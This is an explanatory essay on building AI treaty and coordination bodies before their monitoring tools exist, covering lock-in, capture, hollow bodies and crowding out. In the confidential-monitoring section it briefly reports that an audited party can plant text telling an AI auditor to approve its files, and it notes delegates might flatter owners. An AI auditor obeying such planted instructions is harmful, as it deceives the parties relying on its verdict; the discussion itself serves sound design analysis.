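# The risks of building AI coordination bodies before their tools exist

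## What pre-building means and the four risks raised against it

Coordinating AI means AI tools that help parties reach, judge or verify agreements. One might bargain on its owner's behalf, another might settle a contract dispute, and a third might read a company's secret records and tell a rival only whether the company has kept its word. Versions of all three already work in small settings where mistakes do little harm, but none is yet good enough for two hostile governments to base a treaty on. Some researchers want to prepare now for tools that are good enough. One way to do so is pre-building, which means creating a body, standard or agreement before the tools it will depend on are ready. Critics say that institutions created this early will suit the wrong technology, fall under the control of the wrong people, end up with nothing to do, or block better arrangements later.

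### The tools and how far along they are

Forethought, a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI, gives the most detailed account of coordinating AI in its series *Design sketches for a more sensible world* (2026) and a longer companion piece, *Sketches of some defense-favoured coordination tech*. The term "defense-favoured" is partly a warning, because the same tools would help companies fix prices and conspirators plan a coup. The group therefore wants to speed up only carefully chosen versions.

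In automated negotiation, each party tells an AI delegate what it wants. The delegates then deal with a neutral mediating system, which can take in each side's private limits without revealing them, and searches for bargains both would accept. Each delegate returns with a proposal and an explanation of what a better one would require. Forethought concedes that impossibility theorems imply a party will sometimes gain by misstating its position to the mediator, unless the system gives up many good deals. The security needed for high-stakes bargaining does not exist yet, and nobody has worked out how to keep a delegate loyal to its owner's real interests when flattering answers would please the owner more.

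AI agents can negotiate for people when the stakes are small. In *Project Deal* (2026), the AI company Anthropic interviewed 69 of its employees about what they would buy and sell, gave each a $100 budget and an AI agent, and let the agents haggle with no human sign-off. The agents closed 186 deals worth just over $4,000. In two parallel runs, the company randomly gave some people a weaker model. For the same item, sellers with the stronger model earned $2.68 more and buyers with it paid $2.45 less, on a median price of $12. Yet participants rated the deals as equally fair whichever model had represented them. The experiment is weak evidence about diplomacy, because colleagues trading used goods have little reason to cheat and the market had no neutral mediator. It is more worrying that people didn't notice the disadvantage, because a government with the worse negotiator might not notice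 either.

Cheap arbitration starts with a contract clause that sends any dispute to an AI adjudicator. The system reads the contract, gathers documents and messages, interviews both sides, argues the case from several viewpoints and issues a reasoned judgment. The losing party can pay a small fee for a deeper automated review, a larger one for human auditors, and finally go to court. Cheap arbitration would make possible many deals that never happen because a dispute over them would cost too much. A narrow version is in use at the American Arbitration Association, a provider of private dispute resolution, which opened its AI arbitrator to two-party construction cases decided on documents alone (*AAA-ICDR® AI Arbitrator Now Available for Documents-Only Construction Cases*, 2025). A human arbitrator still reviews the reasoning, revises the draft and signs the award (*AAA® Wins Legalweek Leaders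 in Tech Law Award for the AI Arbitrator*). That review has to be more than a formality, because a Canadian decision set aside an award for overreliance on AI (Law360, *AI Use In Arbitration Faces Red-Line Questions*).

Confidential monitoring matters most for a treaty, and Forethought puts it last in a list ordered roughly from most to least achievable. Organisations A and B jointly hire an AI auditor and set its questions. The auditor reads A's data, asks for anything that seems missing, and tells both sides what it concluded and how good its access was. The operator then deletes the data.

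For this to work, A must be sure that the auditor cannot leak, and B must be sure that nobody has tampered with it. The usual solution is a secure enclave, a protected area of a computer chip that encrypts whatever it processes, so that even the machine's owner cannot read it. The chip signs a fingerprint of the software inside, using a key derived from secrets the manufacturer burned into it. Both parties compare the fingerprint with that of software they have inspected, send in their secrets, and receive only the result they agreed on. Trask, Messing and colleagues (2026), in *Double Blind Evals*, used this method to run private safety tests on a commercial Google model without Google seeing the test questions or the testers seeing the model. A trial of the same approach two years earlier was limited to GPT-2, a model from 2019, and five rows of test data.

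The guarantee holds as long as the cloud provider and the chip manufacturer do not collude. In this pilot, Google owned the model and ran the cloud, which outside testers may accept. The US and Chinese governments would have to agree on whose cloud and chips to trust, which is much harder.

The pilot also ran a fixed set of tests, whereas a treaty monitor would have to judge unfamiliar evidence. *Agentic Witnessing* (Rowstron, 2026) describes a prototype closer to that. An AI auditor inside an enclave inspects private files and can answer only true, false, unsure or error. Each answer reveals at most two bits of information, so a cap of 40 questions limits the leak to about 80 bits, far too little to reconstruct the files. Rowstron tested the auditor on the code behind 21 published computer science papers. The audited party can plant text in its files that instructs the auditor to approve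 them, which is a serious weakness for arms control. The design cannot prevent this and only keeps a signed record of what the auditor read.

*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) accordingly rates enclave checks on AI chips as still needing research before governments can rely on them. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) similarly judged that the vast majority of the verification methods they surveyed needed years of development, and they doubted that existing chips could withstand a determined state.

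### Three things to build early

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) offers a draft agreement to halt the most advanced AI development, so that governments have a text ready once there is political will. A simpler example would be a milder agreement in which the United States, China and any others who join promise that nobody will train a model with more than a set amount of computing power, and that AI monitors in the data centres will check compliance.

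Before the monitors work, the parties could found an inspectorate with a director, a budget, a secretariat (the permanent staff of an international organisation) and a mandate to run the monitors later. Scher and Thiergart point out that human inspectors could count chips and mount cameras immediately, if governments let them in.

They could instead write a technical standard, such as a common format for every data centre to log which chips ran which job, readable by every future monitor. Or they could sign a standby agreement, which sets terms in advance that take effect only when a stated condition is met. For example, the limit might become binding sixty days after testers from both sides have watched the monitors catch 95 of 100 staged violations.

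The three present different problems over time. An inspectorate needs money every year, and its staff have a personal interest in keeping it open. A log format costs little to leave in place but a lot to replace once hundreds of data centres use it. The standby agreement binds nobody until its condition occurs, but its drafters have to guess now which test will matter.

### The case for starting now

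The argument for building early is that treaties take years to produce, while AI changes in months. Bennett (2025), in *Evolution of Treaties*, interviewed 21 negotiators and other specialists and concluded that most arms control instruments are "decades in the making": officials work out definitions and feasible inspection methods long before formal talks begin, then wait for political conditions to improve. Treaties take more time to enter into force after they are signed. In figures from KEI's *Number of Countries to Enter into Force*, this took an average of 4.1 years for 29 intellectual-property treaties and 3.4 years for 21 other agreements, though half of the latter needed less than two. Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, models a pause in AI development between two rival countries during which computing power keeps growing. As it grows, a secret project can catch up with the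 frozen frontier faster, leaving the other country less time to respond. In Gan's worked example, cooperation holds until about month 19, and halving the cost of monitoring extends that to about month 32. These figures come from one set of assumptions, and they measure how long a pause can last once it has begun. Even so, they suggest that cheaper monitoring would make a pause last longer, and that countries that start work on it only after pausing may get it too late.

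Crises shorten the time further. Chesterman (2026), in *Architecture Without an Architect?*, argues that major change in global institutions requires a crisis, as the League of Nations required the First World War. If so, governments will use whatever plans and contacts already exist. Forethought adds that even a neutral AI arbitrator would have to earn a high level of trust before people bound themselves to its decisions for meaningful stakes. The group is unsure how hard it will be to get courts to recognise the rulings, but it counts both problems as reasons to start early, since the lead time might be long. Most of this evidence supports preparation in the broad sense of definitions, prototypes and ongoing talks. It supports a new organisation with a headquarters much less directly, and the four risks apply most strongly to that kind of pre-building.

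### Four ways it can go wrong

Lock-in means that an early choice persists because switching has become costly, even when a better option exists. Suppose the log format in the imagined agreement covers only pre-training, the long first phase in which a model learns from a huge mass of text. Scher and Thiergart already expected that agreements might have to shift to covering later training stages and the running of finished models. By then every data centre would have paid for the old format, and the switching cost could keep the parties monitoring the wrong thing. The sign of lock-in is that the parties admit there is a better option but keep the old one because of the cost of moving. An arrangement's age alone is not evidence of lock-in, since good rules also last.

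Drafters can unintentionally make an agreement harder to change or leave. Under *Article XIV* of the draft treaty on the site If Anyone Builds It, every member must accept an amendment to the main text, so a single state could preserve an obsolete clause indefinitely. The START treaty of 1991, which limited American and Soviet nuclear weapons, was easier to leave. According to *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026), it ran for 15 years with an option to extend, and a party could withdraw on six months' notice if extraordinary events threatened its supreme interests.

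Capture means that a body comes to serve the parties it should check, or the few who control its staff, money or rules. Founding a body early raises this risk because the first to join write the rules. *Intelligent Cause Prioritisation?* (2026) counts one African country in the international network of AI safety institutes and describes a governance architecture that is taking shape without substantial African input. Lopsided membership makes capture easier but doesn't show that it has happened. A sign of capture would be a pattern of rulings that favour the same party even where the body's own rules point the other way.

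A hollow body still exists on paper or holds meetings but cannot do its task. The political scientist Julia Gray calls such organisations "zombies". Their reports and annual meetings continue while inspections stop and posts stay empty. This decay differs from a weak start. *What 80 Years of Arms Control Teaches Us About Military AI* (Wan, Tefera and colleagues, 2026) found that nearly 40% of 128 arms control agreements since 1817 have no oversight mechanism, so they never had inspectors to lose. Bennett thinks that after repeated violations it can be better to end a treaty than to leave it standing as "a monument to what can be ignored".

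Crowding out occurs when an existing body prevents or delays a better one by taking its mandate, money or political attention. The sign of it is that governments reject a concrete proposal for a replacement by pointing to the body they already have. Wan and colleagues describe how states got around one such blockage. The UN forum on certain conventional weapons decides by consensus, so a single objection blocks a decision, and its failure to agree on cluster munitions delayed a treaty. In 2007 a coalition of states left to negotiate elsewhere, allowed voting and set a two-year deadline. The resulting treaty has 111 signatories, but the United States, Russia and China are not among them, and Russia and Ukraine have both used the weapons since.

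The four risks partly exclude one another, though critics sometimes present them as cumulative. A hollow body is a weak obstacle because nobody depends on it and its members lose little by leaving, whereas a locked-in arrangement is strong by definition because people have built things on it. Capture also requires a body with some power worth taking. The most worrying combination is a hollow body that still crowds out others, too weak to act but useful to any government that wants to say it is dealing with the problem. In the imagined agreement, an inspectorate whose monitors never arrive will more likely become hollow, while a log format that everyone adopts will more likely become locked in.

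### Two questions for every case

Most failed institutions in history are not relevant to pre-building. A case's relevance depends on whether the body was built before its tools existed, which of the four failures followed, and whether building early caused that failure.

The first question rules out some well-known failures. New START, the last treaty that limited the American and Russian nuclear arsenals, expired in February 2026 without a successor. Its inspection methods worked, so immature tools did not end it. The cause is political on either of two accounts of the wider decline in verified treaties. Wan and colleagues attribute it to lost trust, while Bennett holds that states can make such treaties out of self-interest without trusting one another.

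The second question is harder because answering it requires knowing what would have happened to the same body had its founders waited. Domestic politics is the usual rival explanation. *Signed but Not Sealed* (Andersson Sundén, Sánchez García and colleagues, 2026) examined which features of arms agreements might explain why states sign but then fail to ratify them. It found no statistically significant effect from the number of verification mechanisms, provisions for compliance and disputes, or whether the agreement was bilateral or multilateral. The paper instead attributes these failures to domestic politics. That explanation is plausible but unproven, because it comes from earlier literature and individual cases.

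Governments that want no real limits may found a powerless body early, for show. Their reluctance would then explain both the early timing and the failure, and advice to wait for better tools would have changed nothing. Bodies that were founded early and succeeded are also relevant evidence, though critics seldom collect these cases.

Scholars have studied early commitment in several ways, each with its own weaknesses. In formal models and laboratory games, researchers can change the timing of a decision while holding everything else fixed, but they also set the payoffs. Statistics on hundreds of international organisations give a base rate for how often such bodies decline, but little information about whether any one of them lacked its tools at the start. Case histories can trace cause and effect in detail, though only for a handful of bodies, which often drew attention because they failed.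 Technical standards provide the clearest examples of switching costs, mostly among firms and engineers with far less at stake than rival armies. The AI bodies that governments have set up since 2020 are closest in subject to the proposals, but they are too new for anyone to know which early choices will last. A finding therefore deserves most weight when two kinds of evidence with different weaknesses support it.

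## Models and laboratory tests of committing too early

### Collingridge's dilemma

In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), the British scholar David Collingridge argued that people can easily change a technology while it is young, but they don't yet know which effects they will want to prevent. Once the effects are obvious, "control has become costly and slow". Croy (1996), in *Collingridge and the Control of Educational Computer Technology*, retells Collingridge's main example, the car. In 1908 a government could easily have altered the design and use of cars, but it could not have foreseen air pollution or the problem of lead in petrol. By 1980 the harms were plain, but so many other technologies depended on the car that changing it meant changing them too, a condition Collingridge called entrenchment.

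Collingridge was writing about technology, but his dilemma also applies to founding an institution for an unfinished technology. Critics of pre-building cite the early half of the dilemma, since nobody in 2026 knows what a treaty monitor will need to read in the data centres of 2031. Supporters cite the late half, since adding monitors will be expensive if companies have already built many data centres with no place for them. The dilemma alone therefore can't settle whether to build now.

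Collingridge's remedy gives more guidance. He thought better forecasting was hopeless, so people should expect mistakes and prefer decisions they can correct. In the definition Croy quotes, a decision is easy to correct when people can discover a mistake quickly and cheaply, and when its costs are small and can soon be removed. In *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*, Genus and Stirling (2018) explain that in practice this means keeping several options open, preferring many small units to a few large ones, and choosing low fixed costs when nobody knows what a correction would cost. Collingridge also listed signs of an inflexible technology, such as a long lead time, heavy capital spending and dependence on specialised infrastructure. His case studies included nuclear power and the US space shuttle.

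By those signs, an inspectorate with a headquarters and hundreds of staff is a poor choice to build early. The log format in the imagined AI agreement is harder to judge, because it looks easy to correct at first but becomes specialised infrastructure as data centres adopt it. A standby agreement fits the advice best, provided the parties can easily revise the condition that triggers it.

Collingridge admitted that flexibility is usually expensive. Croy objects that somebody has to decide how much flexibility to buy before anyone can work out what it is worth. If nobody in 1908 could foresee air pollution, nobody could estimate the cost of monitoring it either. Croy argues that under complete ignorance there is no reason to prefer the flexible path to one picked at random. This is right, but the founders of an AI body would not be completely ignorant. Scher and Thiergart, for instance, could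 already say that agreements might have to move from the first phase of training to later ones. That is enough to justify a revision clause, even if nobody can say what the revision will contain. Croy similarly concludes that some of the options under development, though not necessarily all, should be easy to correct.

### How a small lead becomes permanent

*Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events* (Arthur, 1989) models two technologies that each improve as more people adopt them. In the model, one can become entrenched without anyone making a foolish choice. The same model works for states choosing between two monitoring standards, A and B. The states join one at a time, in an unpredictable order, and never leave. Half of them value A at 10 and B at 8, perhaps because their own companies already keep records in A's style. The other half value B at 10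 and A at 8. Each state that has already joined a standard adds 0.5 to that standard's value, because more foreign inspectors can then read the records.

At first every state joins the body it prefers. Suppose A has reached seven members and B has two. A state that prefers B would now get 8 + 0.5 × 7 = 11.5 from joining A and 10 + 0.5 × 2 = 11 from joining B, so it joins A. Such a state gives up 2 points of taste by joining A but gains half a point for each member by which A is ahead, so it always joins A once the lead exceeds 4. States that prefer A would join it anyway, so from then on every new state joins A and the lead can only grow. The same holds for B if it gets ahead by more than 4.

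Until one standard leads by five members, each new state is equally likely to join either one. *Arthur's model of competing technologies with increasing returns*, an online explanation of the mathematics, treats the gap between the standards as a random walk that stops at either of two points of no return. From a level start, each standard has an even chance of winning. A lead of one member raises that chance to 60%, and a lead of three raises it to 80%. On average the contest is over after 25 states have joined, which is early in a world of nearly 200.

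This process can settle on the standard that serves everyone worse in the long run. Suppose that each member adds 1 point to the value of B but still only 0.5 to A, perhaps because inspectors can extend B's format to new kinds of training. If the first five states all prefer A, which happens one time in 32, the sixth finds A worth at least 10.5 and B worth at most 10. It joins A, as does every state after it. Once forty have joined, A is worth 28 or 30 to a newcomer, depending on its taste. B would be worth 48 or 50 if the same forty had joined it instead, but no state chooses B because it would get only 8 or 10 by joining alone.

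The model also quantifies the late half of Collingridge's dilemma. With the original values, a subsidy of slightly more than 0.5 would persuade the next B-preferring state to join B rather than A when A leads by five, but the subsidy would have to exceed 10.5 when A leads by 25. In an earlier version, *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events*, Arthur (1983) warns that governments cannot easily use subsidies to keep two such options in balance, because a small payment has no effect and a large one tips everybody to the other side.

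Lock-in requires a standard to keep becoming more attractive as members join. If extra members made no difference, or made a standard less attractive, the two standards would end up with equal shares whatever the order of arrival. Both standards can also survive if the benefit of extra members runs out early enough. If only the first three members add value, for example, A's advantage from membership never exceeds 1.5, which is less than the 2 points of taste, so states that prefer B go on joining B. An agreement on the largest AI systems might be like this, because a handful of governments matter most and the fortieth signature adds little. A file format carries a greater risk of lock-in, because every additional data centre, auditor and software supplier that uses it makes it more useful to the rest.

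To keep the model simple, Arthur assumed that adopters must choose when their turn comes, that they look only at past choices, and that nobody can bargain or set prices. Governments can postpone a decision, sign together as a bloc, or pay one another to move, which should make bad lock-in rarer among states than in the model. They can also look ahead, but this helps less, because governments that expect others to join a body have a reason to join it sooner, and Arthur found that such expectations can make lock-in worse.

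### How often does harmful lock-in happen?

Arthur and the economic historian Paul David both used the QWERTY keyboard as their standard example. In Arthur's telling, Christopher Sholes arranged the letters in 1873 to stop typewriters' type bars from jamming. Remington produced about a thousand of these machines, employers bought them, typists learned the layout, and rival layouts vanished. Arthur repeated a report that the Dvorak keyboard of 1932 was 35% faster. In *The Fable of the Keys*, Liebowitz and Margolis (1990) reviewed ergonomic studies and the records of typing experiments, and found virtually no evidence that QWERTY is inferior to Dvorak.

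Margolis and Liebowitz argue more broadly that harmful lock-in is rare. An old choice may persist and do no harm. It may turn out badly although nobody could have known better at the time. Or it may be a mistake that people could have avoided when they made it, and they count only this last kind as a real failure. Margolis and Liebowitz (1998) concluded that claims about inferior outcomes had no empirical support in private markets and rested on fairly narrow theoretical assumptions.

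Later work has mostly strengthened their case on keyboards. Galbraith and Kay (2025), in *Hidden in Plain Sight*, argue that QWERTY was part of an efficient business and patent strategy rather than an accident. *QWERTY is efficient* (2016) analyses a model in which people choose between two networks at different times. In this model, if the network with the lower intrinsic quality prevails, that outcome is efficient, and people may even switch to the better network when they would do better to stay. But showing that QWERTY is tolerable does not refute the general theory, as Bozzo (2009) points out on the economics blog Angry Bear.

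The reply is weaker for treaties than for typewriters. Margolis and Liebowitz limited their verdict to private markets and added that "in nonmarket contexts less is known". The owner of a better technology can profit by paying the first customers to switch, but a better treaty has no owner who could profit this way. Railway gauges are a closer comparison than keyboards. The encyclopedia entry *Path Dependence* explains that a gauge is more valuable to a railway when more of the connecting lines use it, so a line that changes alone cuts itself off from its neighbours. Official backing does not guarantee lock-in, since many governments promoted the OSI network standards and the internet's protocols still became the standard.

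Mistakes in pre-building are also hard to classify as either avoidable or unforeseeable. Founders cannot know which design will turn out wrong, but they know that the tools are unfinished and that they could wait. If they build anyway and the design fails, they cannot claim the risk was unforeseeable. Whether building early was a mistake depends on what they would have lost by waiting.

### When waiting pays

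The answer depends on the switching cost, as an invented example shows. Suppose the parties to the imagined AI agreement score every outcome in points. If they wait until the monitors work and then build an inspectorate, they get 60, because the inspectorate arrives late.

If they build the whole inspectorate now, they pay 5 to set it up. There is an even chance that the design fits the finished monitors, in which case the inspectorate is ready at once and yields 100. Otherwise they have to replace it, and they end up with 60 minus the switching cost, s. The expected value is

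−5 + 0.5 × 100 + 0.5 × (60 − s) = 75 − 0.5s.

This beats waiting only when s is below 30.

The third choice is a standby agreement, which also costs 5. It yields 85, less than a perfectly designed inspectorate but more than a late one, because the parties have settled the terms and can fit the details to whatever monitors appear. The danger is that it withers: officials move on, nobody updates the text, and the parties have to replace it, which leaves them with 60 − s. If the chance of withering is h, the expected value is

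−5 + (1 − h) × 85 + h × (60 − s) = 80 − 25h − hs.

The table compares the choices for three switching costs and two values of h. The higher value, 0.38, comes from the share of international organisations that Gray classified as zombies. The other numbers are made up, so the results illustrate the reasoning but don't estimate anything about a real agreement.

| Switching cost (s) | Wait | Build in full now | Standby, h = 0.2 | Standby, h = 0.38 |
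|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 60 | 70 | 73 | 66.7 |
| 30 | 60 | 60 | 69 | 59.1 |
| 50 | 60 | 50 | 65 | 51.5 |

If a standby agreement withers one time in five, it is the best choice in every row. At 0.38 it is never the best, and the best choice is to build in full when switching costs are low and to wait when they are high. The turning point is an h of about 0.36, so a small error in the estimate would reverse the advice. Gray's figure therefore deserves little weight here, especially as it describes organisations, and a standby agreement may have no staff or budget to lose.

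Other changes matter at least as much. If the chance that an early design fits is three in four, building in full beats waiting for switching costs up to 100. That limit falls to about 7 if the chance is one in four. Supporters of early building would also say that 60 is too high a score for waiting, since a crisis might come first. Lowering that score by one point, with the other payoffs unchanged, raises the acceptable switching cost by 2.

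The example's most doubtful simplification is that both early options have the same switching cost. A withered agreement that nobody relies on should cost less to replace than a working inspectorate with contracts and trained staff. If replacing the agreement costs 10, regardless of the inspectorate's switching cost, the standby option is worth 66.7 even at the pessimistic h. It then always beats waiting, and it beats building in full once the inspectorate's switching cost passes about 17. The case against standby agreements is therefore strongest if a withered one still blocks its replacement, which is the crowding-out risk, but the example cannot show how often that happens.

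### Do groups get stuck on the worse option?

Laboratory games can test whether people escape from a bad early choice. In *The Quest for QWERTY*, Hossain and Morgan (2009) tested David's argument that a head start makes users expect the inferior option to prevail, and that this expectation then fulfils itself. They divided 80 participants into groups of four, each with two players of one type and two of another, like buyers and sellers. The game lasted 15 periods. For the first five, only one platform was open, usually the worse one. After that, each player chose between two platforms in every period. A platform paid a player more when more players of the opposite type were on it, and somewhat less when the other player of the same type was there too.

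*Platform Selection in the Lab* (Heggedal and Helland, 2014) reprints the payoffs from Hossain and Morgan's experiment. In one version, after access fees, each player earned 7 points if all four used the worse platform and 9 if all four used the better one. Anyone who moved alone earned 1, so a group could get stuck on the worse platform. According to a summary from the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology (HKUST, 2010), every market settled on a single platform and none chose the inferior one. When the better platform had a higher fee, its share grew more slowly but still reached 90% after four periods. Hossain and Morgan concluded that economic theorists worry about a danger that real markets seldom face.

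Bozzo objects that the experiment leaves out what causes lock-in in Arthur's model. The payoffs stop rising once all four players are on a platform, and one platform is better for everybody. The players also choose at the same time, so luck in the order of arrival plays no part. The criticism is sound for Arthur's model, but the game is still a fair test of David's argument about expectations.

The result is also fragile. Heggedal and Helland repeated the experiment with 108 business students in Norway and got nearly the same outcome with the original payoffs. They then raised only the payoff for a player who is on the worse platform with both players of the opposite type and no rival, such as a lone seller facing two buyers. In one version, this payoff rose from 13 points to 24 before fees. In standard theory the change should make no difference, because nobody is in that position once everyone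 settles on one platform. But in that version the better platform's share was below 30% over the last ten periods, while with the original payoffs it had stayed above 80% after the early rounds.

Players were also less likely to choose the better platform when the worse one came first, by 9 percentage points with the original payoffs and 11 with the changed ones. The effect was statistically weaker with the original payoffs. But the groups that failed did not lock in to the worse platform. In the final set of rounds, players with the changed payoffs switched platforms from one period to the next 27% of the time, compared with 4% for those with the original payoffs. The experiment is therefore better evidence of disorder than of lock-in. In an AI agreement, the equivalent of the lone seller might be a company that hopes to be the only supplier of monitors under an inferior scheme. It could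 keep the parties from agreeing on a better scheme even if it never became the only supplier.

Differences in taste can also let two arrangements coexist. Hossain, Minor and Morgan (2011), in *Competing Matchmakers*, found that markets tipped to the more efficient platform when the platforms differed mainly in quality. They then made each platform suit one type of player. According to the Kellogg Insight article *Why Markets Tip to One Platform (or Not)* (2012), the platforms coexisted only when these type-specific rewards substantially outweighed the difference in quality. If the American and Chinese governments each strongly preferred a standard built around their own chips, they would be more likely to end up with two incompatible standards than with one bad one.

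### Do small early groups grow into good large ones?

A different kind of game, the minimum-effort game, is relevant to hollow bodies. Each player picks a number from 1 to 7. Raising the lowest number picked by one adds 20 cents to everyone's payoff, and raising one's own number by one costs 10 cents. Each player earns 90 cents if all pick 7 and 30 cents if all pick 1, but a player who picks 7 while somebody else picks 1 loses 30 cents. Nobody gains by picking a lower number than everyone else, but a low number is safer if others might pick one. In earlier experiments, most pairs reached 7, while every group of 14 to 16 fell to 1. A treaty body in which each government does only as much as the least committed member closely resembles those large groups.

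Weber (2006), in *Managing Growth to Achieve Efficient Coordination in Large Groups*, tested whether a large group could do better by starting small. Five groups of 12 students played at full size from the first round, and in all five the lowest choice fell to 1. Twelve other groups began with two active players and added the rest gradually, almost always one at a time. In nine of these, newcomers had seen the lowest choice of every earlier round. Five of the nine held a lowest choice of 3 or more for at least two rounds at full size, and three of those five reached 7. In the other three groups, newcomers knew nothing about earlier rounds, and the lowest choice had fallen to 1 in all three by the time they had eight members.

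The sample is small, and the advantage of growing with a shared history was only marginally significant when Weber treated each group as a single observation. In a related experiment, Weber let one player act as manager and decide when to add people. All four managers expanded too fast at first, and effort fell. Two started again more slowly and reached 12 players with lowest choices of 6 and 7. Weber suggested that managers might do better to expand a group only after it has met certain conditions. A standby agreement could use the same rule to admit new members.

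In one of the nine groups, players came to expect the lowest choice to drop by one whenever somebody joined, and several lowered their own choices in advance. An early body that tolerates small violations each time it admits new members might similarly lead its members to expect more violations as it grows.

Newer experiments with different rules also support starting small. In *Efficient Large-Size Coordination via Voluntary Group Formation* (Yang, Xu and colleagues, 2017), players could leave groups, groups could merge, and larger groups could earn more. Efficient large groups came to prevail in most communities. They grew around small groups whose members made the maximum effort and did not panic at an occasional dip. *Growing Groups, Cooperation, and the Rate of Entry* (Ranehill, Schneider and Weber, 2014) used a game in which players can profit from letting others contribute, which is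 much closer to arms control. Slow growth produced more cooperation and higher earnings than fast growth, for both founding members and newcomers.

These results favour founding a coordination body early, because newcomers need to see a record of good conduct, which takes time to build. They also favour a small club over a universal organisation. They don't support fixing the technical design early, because 7 is the best choice in every round of Weber's game and no new invention changes that.

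### From students to states

Experiments in which students play for less than a dollar a round are weak evidence about how governments behave. Students lose little from a mistake and can try again within minutes. A state may have one chance in a decade to renegotiate, and if it wrongly trusts a rival's monitors, the rival may gain a military lead. Each student also decides alone, whereas ministries, legislatures and companies with interests in the old arrangement can block a government's choice.

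Heggedal and Helland did not let their players communicate, whereas diplomats can talk, sign binding promises and move on an agreed date, which should make it easier to leave a bad standard together. But communication does not always solve the problem, and Weber cites experiments in which large groups still found coordination difficult after communicating. The governments that matter most may coordinate more easily because there are few of them, and pairs do far better than large groups in the minimum-effort game. However, neither player in those pairs gained from the other's loss, as rival governments might.

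Switching was also nearly free, since players in the platform games paid an access fee but nothing extra for moving. The games could therefore show only whether people find it hard to move together, not what happens when each party has paid for equipment and training that a move would waste.

In all three main experiments, the players knew the payoffs before their first choice, but the founders of an AI inspectorate would have to choose a design before anyone knew which one would work. An experiment closer to their problem would hide the better platform until late in the game, charge players for moving, and let some of them pay to wait.

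## What happened to hundreds of international organisations

Governments have founded more than 500 international organisations since 1815, and political scientists have recorded what happened to them. The members were real states with money and reputations to lose, so these records avoid the main weakness of the laboratory games.

### How many end, and how

*Death of international organizations* (Eilstrup-Sangiovanni, 2018) traced 561 organisations that states founded between 1815 and 2005. Each had at least three member states, a permanent secretariat, and regular meetings and budgets. By 2015, 218 of them (39%) had ceased to exist.

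The work of many of the 218 organisations that ended continued elsewhere. States replaced 61 with a legal successor and merged 40 into other bodies. They dissolved 58 outright, and another 48 faded away, which in most cases means they showed no sign of activity for ten years. Only four ended because their founding treaty expired. About 110, a fifth of all the organisations counted, therefore ended without a formal successor or merger.

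*Institutional design for a post-liberal order* (Debre and Dijkstra, 2020) found similar proportions in a sample of 150 organisations, drawn at random within regions and policy fields, with prominent bodies such as the UN then added. By 2014, 89 were still operating, 25 had been replaced by another organisation or had joined one, and 36 had died. A stricter recount of 534 organisations in *The Death of Major International Organizations* (Dijkstra and Debre, 2022) found 140 deaths, or 26%. Only 10% of the major organisations had died, compared with 33% of the minor ones. Researchers disagree even about famous cases. Eilstrup-Sangiovanni treats the League of Nations as succeeded by the UN, while Dijkstra and Debre count it as a death.

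The successions are the best evidence against permanent lock-in. *To reform or to replace?* (Eilstrup-Sangiovanni and Verdier, 2024) counts some 60 organisations that states replaced directly with a legal successor over the past century. Many theorists had expected states to reform old organisations instead, because negotiating a new one is hard. Eilstrup-Sangiovanni concludes that theories of lock-in may overstate the forces protecting existing institutions, and suggests that starting again may let members escape a veto that blocks reform.

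These counts also have limits as evidence. A successor can inherit much of the old design, as when the Organisation for European Economic Cooperation became the OECD in 1961 with the same Paris headquarters and mostly the same members. Replacement can also take decades. Governments revised the 1947 world trade agreement in eight rounds of talks before the World Trade Organization replaced it in 1995. Nobody has counted the cases in which members wanted a replacement but couldn't agree on one.

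Debre and Dijkstra also found, as lock-in would predict, that organisations with strong institutions, such as courts or enforcement powers, had about an 80% lower risk of being replaced than weak ones. The estimate rests on only 16 replacements, so the true effect could be much smaller. In the imagined AI agreement, this finding suggests that an inspectorate with power to punish violations would be harder to replace than a small office that collects reports. In the study, members were more likely to replace an organisation when their preferences diverged.

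### Technical bodies and security bodies

Eilstrup-Sangiovanni used a proportional hazards model to estimate how each feature of an organisation affected its risk of ending at any given time, holding its other features constant. Technical and scientific bodies had about a 40% lower risk than economic ones. When they ended, they were more likely than other types to merge or gain a successor, since states still needed the work done. Security bodies had about an 80% higher risk of ending without a successor than economic ones.

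An AI inspectorate would belong to both groups, because its work would be technical and its purpose would be security. The First World War shows how technical work and security can conflict. Seventeen of the 19 technical organisations survived the war, but neither security organisation did. The survivors included the telegraph and postal unions, which were very useful but had little strategic importance. States had founded a similar body for European railways in 1882 so that rolling stock could cross borders. But armies also moved by rail, and France and Germany fought for control of the organisation. It was practically deadlocked after 1914 and dissolved in 1938.

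AI monitoring would probably resemble the railways more than the post. The parties might see a shared log format for data centres as a dull engineering matter when they adopt it, then compete to control it once it determines which military projects inspectors can see.

Organisations that survived the war also had more members, averaging 14 in 1914 compared with 7 for those that did not. Eilstrup-Sangiovanni suggests that a large and varied membership brings more resources and makes it more likely that someone will still need the organisation in a crisis. This seems to conflict with Weber's experiments, in which large groups did badly unless they started small. But the long-lived organisations grew, from an average of 18 members in 1914 to 125 in 2015. The findings are compatible if organisations can start small and admit members gradually, although successful organisations may simply attract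 more members.

### The first twenty years

Young organisations are the most vulnerable. In Eilstrup-Sangiovanni's data, 22% of the deaths came within ten years of founding and 51% within twenty. The risk fell after about three decades and levelled off at around fifty years. Debre and Dijkstra found a similar pattern, with the highest risk in the first 20 to 30 years.

The share of all organisations that ended in their first decade is the more useful figure for pre-building, and it was only 8% (47 of 561). If the monitors in the imagined agreement took ten years to develop, an inspectorate with average odds of survival would very probably still exist when they were ready. But an inspectorate without its main tool might do worse than average, because it would have little to show its members during its riskiest years.

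It is also unclear why the risk of ending falls as organisations age. New organisations may lack experience, recognition and settled routines, which would be a reason to start early and build these up. Alternatively, the weak organisations may end first, in which case age itself does not protect them. The First World War gives some support to the second explanation, since the organisations that survived were on average only a year older than those that ended.

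One of those that ended was a technical body founded in 1902 to standardise the names of drugs. It had nine members when the war cut off travel and money. Governments resumed the work between the wars, and the World Health Organization took it over after 1948. The members had no permanent organisation for the work for decades, though the original body did not block a better one.

### Bodies that exist but don't work

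An organisation can survive for decades while achieving little. In *Life, Death, or Zombie?*, Gray (2018) examined 70 economic organisations between 1948 and 2013, all of which had a secretariat and aimed at least for free trade among their members. About 52% were alive, 38% were zombies of this kind, and 10% were dead.

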